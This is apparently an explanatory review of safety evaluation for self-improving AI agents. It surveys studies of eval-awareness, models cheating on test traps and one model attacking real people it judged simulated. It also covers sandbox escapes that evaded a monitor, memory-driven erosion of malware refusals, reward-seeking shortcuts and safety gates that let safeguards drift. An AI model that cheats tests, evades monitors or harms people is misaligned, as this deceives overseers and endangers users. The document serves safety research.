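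The results are tentative, since peralice did the work in a couple of days and tried the added sentence in only one environment. The 34% may also underestimate b, because the model may have suspected a test even without the sentence. In a wider set of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and the next best model in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws. A gate based on the traps could therefore have made the model look more honest than it is elsewhere.

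*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, comparing tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results. Giving it a false objective made them substantially worse.

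These findings are compatible with peralice's. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned a benchmark but also described it as a measure of how agents behave, which is a strong hint about what the evaluators want. An agent that misreads the purpose of a test may do worse than it would in real use, so a gate could also reject a good candidate.

A model can become more aware of oversight without any lasting change in its conduct. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, a model has to give a safety board a copy of answers it has already submitted in private, and may falsify them. During training, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it started. In the scenario about falsifying a log, later training reduced misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7% and visible metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model acquired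 better reasons for behaving well or only stopped writing about the grading.

Models can also mistake real situations for tests. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Designing a gate to excuse such behaviour would mean assuming that the model can reliably tell a simulation from reality.

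### Making tests harder to recognise

Making tests more like ordinary use can reduce the error q(b − a) by lowering q. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research, and whether they could tell tests from deployment. A related UK AISI tool simulates a coding agent inside such a company. Models considered whether they were being tested much less often with this tool than with the open-source framework on which the institute built it.

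Rejecting every candidate that mentions being tested is risky, because it would also favour candidates that recognise tests without mentioning it. OpenAI warns that penalising this kind of reasoning during training may have the same effect, by teaching a model to avoid detection.

Designers can also keep monitoring a candidate after the gate accepts it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. If monitoring reveals a problem, an operator who kept the previous version can restore it. But some agents can evade monitors too. 凤凰网科技 reports a UK AISI experiment in which models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor examined their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with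 less than 15% for models tested earlier. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and the tested version lacked its usual safeguards. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

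## Changes in values and safety that performance tests miss

An accurate score on a well-protected test can still miss an important change in an agent. Suppose a coding agent's success rate rises from 40% to 45% on a benchmark large enough to rule out luck. The new version is better at those tasks, but if none of them includes a request for malware, the score is the same whether the agent would refuse such a request or carry it out.

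### Where an agent's goals reside

An agent built on a language model has no stored utility function. Several parts together determine what it tries to do:

- The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold general tendencies such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests.
- The prompt states the task and the rules.
- The memory holds records of earlier work, which the model may imitate.
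- The tools carry out the model's decisions, and their default settings affect what a decision does.

In a search such as the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the selection rule, which is outside any single agent, also matters because it determines which agents have descendants. Over many generations, it favours whatever raises the score.

The DGM freezes the model's weights and changes only the scaffold, so the model's output probabilities for any given input text stay the same. But the input text includes the prompt, memories and tool results, and the agent can change all of these. If a new version adds the line "finish every task without asking for confirmation" to the prompt, the agent may start deleting files without asking, which it didn't do before, even though its weights haven't changed.

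A change to a tool can matter even if the model's output stays the same word for word. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose tool was changed so that hiding sensitive details became an option instead of the default. A model that called this tool in the usual way would disclose more than before.

Freezing the weights still prevents further training from weakening the model's existing tendencies, and Ren and colleagues note that changes to a scaffold are usually easier to reverse than changes to a model.

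### The misevolution study

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They studied four routes of change: further training of the model, accumulated memory, new tools, and a new workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer). For three of these, they compared agents before and after the change:

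| Route | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute Zero, four models | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0–70.5% | 57.0–63.5% |
| Model | Absolute Zero, two coding models | Refusals to write malware | 31.3% and 32.5% | 0.6% and 5.0% |
| Model | SEAgent | Unsafe actions completed on a computer | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent | Refusals to write malware | 99.4% | 54.4% |
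| Workflow | AFlow | Refusals to write malware | 36.3% | 5.6% |

In Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and trains on its own attempts to solve them. The model's safety fell even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful, and in a run of 200 training steps it fell gradually. SEAgent, which operates a computer, trains on tasks of increasing difficulty. Before training, it refused to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but after training it edited the video.

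SE-Agent's weights stayed fixed while it worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote summaries of useful strategies, which became part of its input. Its refusal rate on requests for malware fell by 45 percentage points, and its success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The rise in success was smaller than the fall in refusals because the agent neither refused nor succeeded in about a quarter of cases.

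AFlow's final workflow makes three independent attempts at each task, then has a model combine them into one answer. Shao and colleagues found that this last step tended to favour the more detailed attempt, even when it was more harmful. Suppose each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time, and the last step always returns an answer if any attempt gives one. The workflow then refuses only when all three attempts do, which happens in 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of cases. The measured rate of 5.6% is close to this, so the workflow could have produced it without the model itself becoming more likely to write malware.

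Shao and colleagues measured how often agents that build their own tools behaved unsafely, but did not compare them with earlier versions of the agents. Each agent first wrote a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive. It then faced a similar job with a hidden danger, such as an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models and 25 pairs of jobs, the agents acted unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In another test, the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most careful of six models refused only 7.3% of the time, but 69.0% when it was told to check for safety.

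Similar remedies on the other routes helped less. Prompting SE-Agent to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original 64.0%.

### Studies from 2026

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether experience with only harmless tasks could make an agent less safe. They froze the weights of seven models and let agents collect experience in web browsing and simulated housework. All seven then carried out a larger share of harmful requests on each of three benchmarks. On one web benchmark, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

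A longer input can itself change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In this part of the study, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51% with memories but only to 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the memories caused most of the rise.

Das and colleagues gave personal assistants a series of ordinary tasks and let them edit their instructions, memory or tools. The assistants then completed 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for versions that could not change. They also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, and the unchanged versions in none, but the researchers had searched for tests that only the changed version would fail, which exaggerates the difference. Across every test tried during the search, the changed assistants behaved unsafely in 32% and the unchanged ones in 24%. Even these rates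 come from a search for failures, so they do not estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save procedures from past tasks as reusable skills. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 of them later caused harm in a new session. An agent that had followed an unsafe instruction could repeat the procedure during a harmless task, even though the instruction was no longer present.

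Self-modification that changes a model's weights can cause large losses in safety. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps of self-training, across three model families and two training methods.

### A lost safeguard or a new goal

An agent that carries out harmful requests it used to refuse has lost a safeguard, but its goal may still be to do what the user asks. It would show evidence of a new goal if it pursued something nobody asked for and changed its methods when the old ones stopped working.

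Most of these results are evidence of lost safeguards. Zhao and colleagues examined cases where memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that the memories mainly described how to complete tasks, with little about when to stop. But some of the original responses had been safe only by accident. In up to 39% of the housework cases, depending on the model, the memories mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a task it had previously failed.

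Another of Shao and colleagues' memory experiments comes closest to showing a new goal. They wrote 40 cases in which an agent's past successes suggested a bad shortcut. For example, a customer-service agent with memories of refunds bringing high ratings might offer a refund to a customer who had not asked for one. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took such shortcuts in more than 60% of cases. None of the seven models tested did so without the memories.

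This agent might be seeking high ratings or only imitating its earlier actions. One test is to tell it that a particular customer will give a low rating if offered a refund. An agent seeking high ratings should not offer that customer a refund, while one that imitates may still do so. Either way, the cause is in the agent's memory, which an operator can delete.

Shao and colleagues chose these memories to make the shortcuts attractive. In a more realistic simulation, an agent built up its own memories over 100 rounds of customer service. It behaved safely until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and then its safety fell sharply. But simulated customers can also be unrealistic, like the one in the sales simulation, who gave a high rating only if the agent lied about the product.

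### Reports of no harm

Zhang and colleagues found "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the agents that the DGM produced in its main runs. They describe checking the agents by monitoring their performance and code changes. This might have exposed an obvious attempt at sabotage, but not a fall in refusals like SE-Agent's, which also came from practising on SWE-bench. Liu and colleagues say they did not carry out dedicated safety audits of the agents from their Mendel Gödel Machine.

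Some experiments looked for harm and found little. In *Masked Erosion*, So and colleagues deleted safety instructions from a simulated shop assistant, including one to ask customers before changing an order. The DeepSeek model behind it still asked before all 136 changes. In 72 runs of a privacy simulation without written safeguards, the model leaked no records. Deleting an instruction makes little difference if the model would behave that way without it.

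### Adding safety to the gate

A gate can require a candidate to pass a safety test as well as a performance test. One approach is to veto any candidate that shows a named failure, however much its performance has improved. Soni's gate, for example, accepts a change only if it brings a verified improvement and passes red-team testing, which tries to provoke failures.

A strict veto can be impractical when behaviour varies between runs. If the original agent shows a named failure in 1% of runs, a safety test with 200 runs will reject even an exact copy of that agent about 87% of the time.

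A weighted score instead allows some harm in exchange for better performance. If S is the success rate and H the rate of harmful behaviour, both in percentage points, a gate might require an increase in

S − 2H.

A candidate that gains 5 points in S and adds 2 points to H scores 1 point higher overall and passes. The designers have in effect chosen how much performance makes up for each point of harm, so a large enough gain in performance can always outweigh the harm. *SAGE* (2026) applies a similar idea to performance alone, with an extra penalty for tasks that the previous version solved and the candidate fails.

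A non-inferiority test requires the candidate to be no worse than a reference version by more than a set margin m. If R is the refusal rate on harmful requests, the condition is

R(candidate) ≥ R(reference) − m.

Under this condition, better performance cannot make up for a larger loss of safety, as it can in a weighted score. How much the condition protects safety over many generations depends on which reference it uses.

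### Small losses that add up

Suppose the original agent refuses 95% of harmful requests, and each new version may lose at most 0.5 points compared with its parent. After 80 generations, the total loss can reach

80 × 0.5 = 40 points,

which leaves a refusal rate of 55%. Every decision along the way was correct according to the rule, even with perfect measurements.

If the original agent's refusal rate is 95% and the gate compares every candidate with that original, allowing a loss of 2 points, the rate can never fall below 93%. An agent that loses half a point each time passes four times and fails the fifth, when it would be 2.5 points below the original. Comparing with the original also makes accumulated losses easier to detect. Detecting a half-point loss takes a very large test, but a few dozen requests are usually enough to notice a fall from 95% to 55%.

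A gate that compares each candidate only with the original agent can miss later losses in safety. If an early change raises the refusal rate to 99%, the gate will let later versions fall back to 93%. Designers can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with the safest version so far. They also need separate limits for each kind of harm, because an agent could refuse more requests for malware and fewer for private data while its overall refusal rate stayed the same.

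Medical regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer repeatedly updates its software. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls the gradual decline that can result "bio-creep". In its simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies that did not control their error rates. Two policies that did control them limited the decline and still approved most of the useful changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that such error control can fail if the data change over time, for example because the software is used on different patients.

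Gao and colleagues' TRUST gate tolerates small losses in performance. If designers applied the same rule to a safety score, the gate would allow the same drift in safety.

### An experiment with safety gates

So and colleagues tested how well different gates protect written safeguards. In their main experiment, an agent uses apps for one person, and its notes sometimes contain another person's password. Four safeguards help prevent misuse. For example, each note names its owner, and one rule requires the agent to check a password against the user's own records before using it.

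In each of eight generations, the researchers proposed deleting one safeguard, and the gate compared the two versions on 40 tasks, about four of which contained another person's password. They ran this process six times for each gate and counted a final version as unsafe if it misused passwords in more than 5% of runs. They also tested the final versions with Qwen3-30B, a weaker model than the DeepSeek model used during the process:

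| Gate | Unsafe at the end | Success on harmless tasks | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any higher task score | 5 of 6 | 36% | 48% |
| Also rejects new harm seen in the 40 tasks | 1 of 6 | 41% | 40% |
| Also checks for harm in 120 extra runs | 0 of 6 | 44% | 21% |
| Also requires safety after the loss of any one remaining safeguard | 0 of 6 | 37% | 4% |
| Accepts only statistically significant gains in task score | 0 of 6 | 39% | 0.4% |

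The safety checks helped, but the first two kinds shared a weakness. They allowed an agent to delete a safeguard while another still prevented misuse, because the deletion caused no visible harm. The agent then had less protection if the remaining safeguard failed. The gate in the fourth row checks for this loss of protection by removing each remaining safeguard in turn and testing the result.

The gate in the last row protected the safeguards by rejecting nearly every change, including useful ones, and does not test safety. In simulations by So and colleagues, it accepted an edit that truly raised the success rate by 7.5 points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the gate in the first row. For a gain of 27.5 points, the figures were 91% and 100%.

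This protection disappears when safeguards reduce performance. In a second experiment, an agent clears old entries from a computer system and has only three steps for each job, so a safeguard such as asking the owner before deleting an entry uses up time. The agent completed 30% of harmless jobs with all four safeguards and 100% without them. Deleting safeguards therefore really improved the measured score, and 7 of 12 runs with the gate that required significant gains ended with an unsafe agent.

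More accurate performance tests made the agents less safe. In one version of the experiment, asking the owner, a safeguard, lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points. All six agents stayed safe when the gate used 20 tasks per comparison, but all six became unsafe when it used 40, because it could then detect the benefit of deleting the safeguard.

The gate that tested the loss of each safeguard kept every agent safe in the three-step experiment but lowered the success rate by 35 points. Forbidding changes to the rule about asking the owner also kept all six agents safe and lowered the success rate by only 5 points, but it requires designers to know in advance which rule matters. Because So and colleagues planted most of the deletions, their results show how gates respond to such changes, not how often agents propose them.

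Keeping a rule's wording intact does not always preserve the behaviour it is meant to produce. So and colleagues also ran GEPA, an existing program that improves prompts, on the password tasks. All three final prompts kept the password rules word for word, but two gained an instruction to log in with the stored passwords. DeepSeek still never misused the passwords. The weaker model misused them in 2 of 40 runs with one of these two prompts and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original.

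Mao and colleagues tested a different kind of safety gate, which checks each skill when the agent saves it and again before the agent reuses it. The gate reduced harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, while performance on harmless tasks during learning stayed within 0.4 points.

### Behaviour and goals

A safety test measures behaviour, so it supports a claim about behaviour fairly directly. If an agent refuses 95 of 100 requests chosen at random from a large collection, it will probably refuse about 95% of the collection, as long as it behaves the same way outside the test. A claim about the agent's goal also requires an explanation of why it refused.

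In one of So and colleagues' runs, the gate that rejected changes causing new harm in its 40 tasks accepted three deletions, which left only the rule to check passwords against the user's records. The final version misused passwords in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek, which still counted as safe, but in 57.5% with the weaker model. The low rate had depended on how reliably DeepSeek followed the one remaining rule.

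An agent's refusals can be equally hard to interpret. It may refuse to write malware because it aims to avoid harm, or only because its prompt forbids malware. Repeating the test with the same prompt won't show which, but removing the rule might. If the agent then writes the malware, its earlier refusals depended on the rule. If it still refuses, something else is the cause, perhaps its training, which may have taught it to refuse such requests without giving it a general aim to avoid harm.
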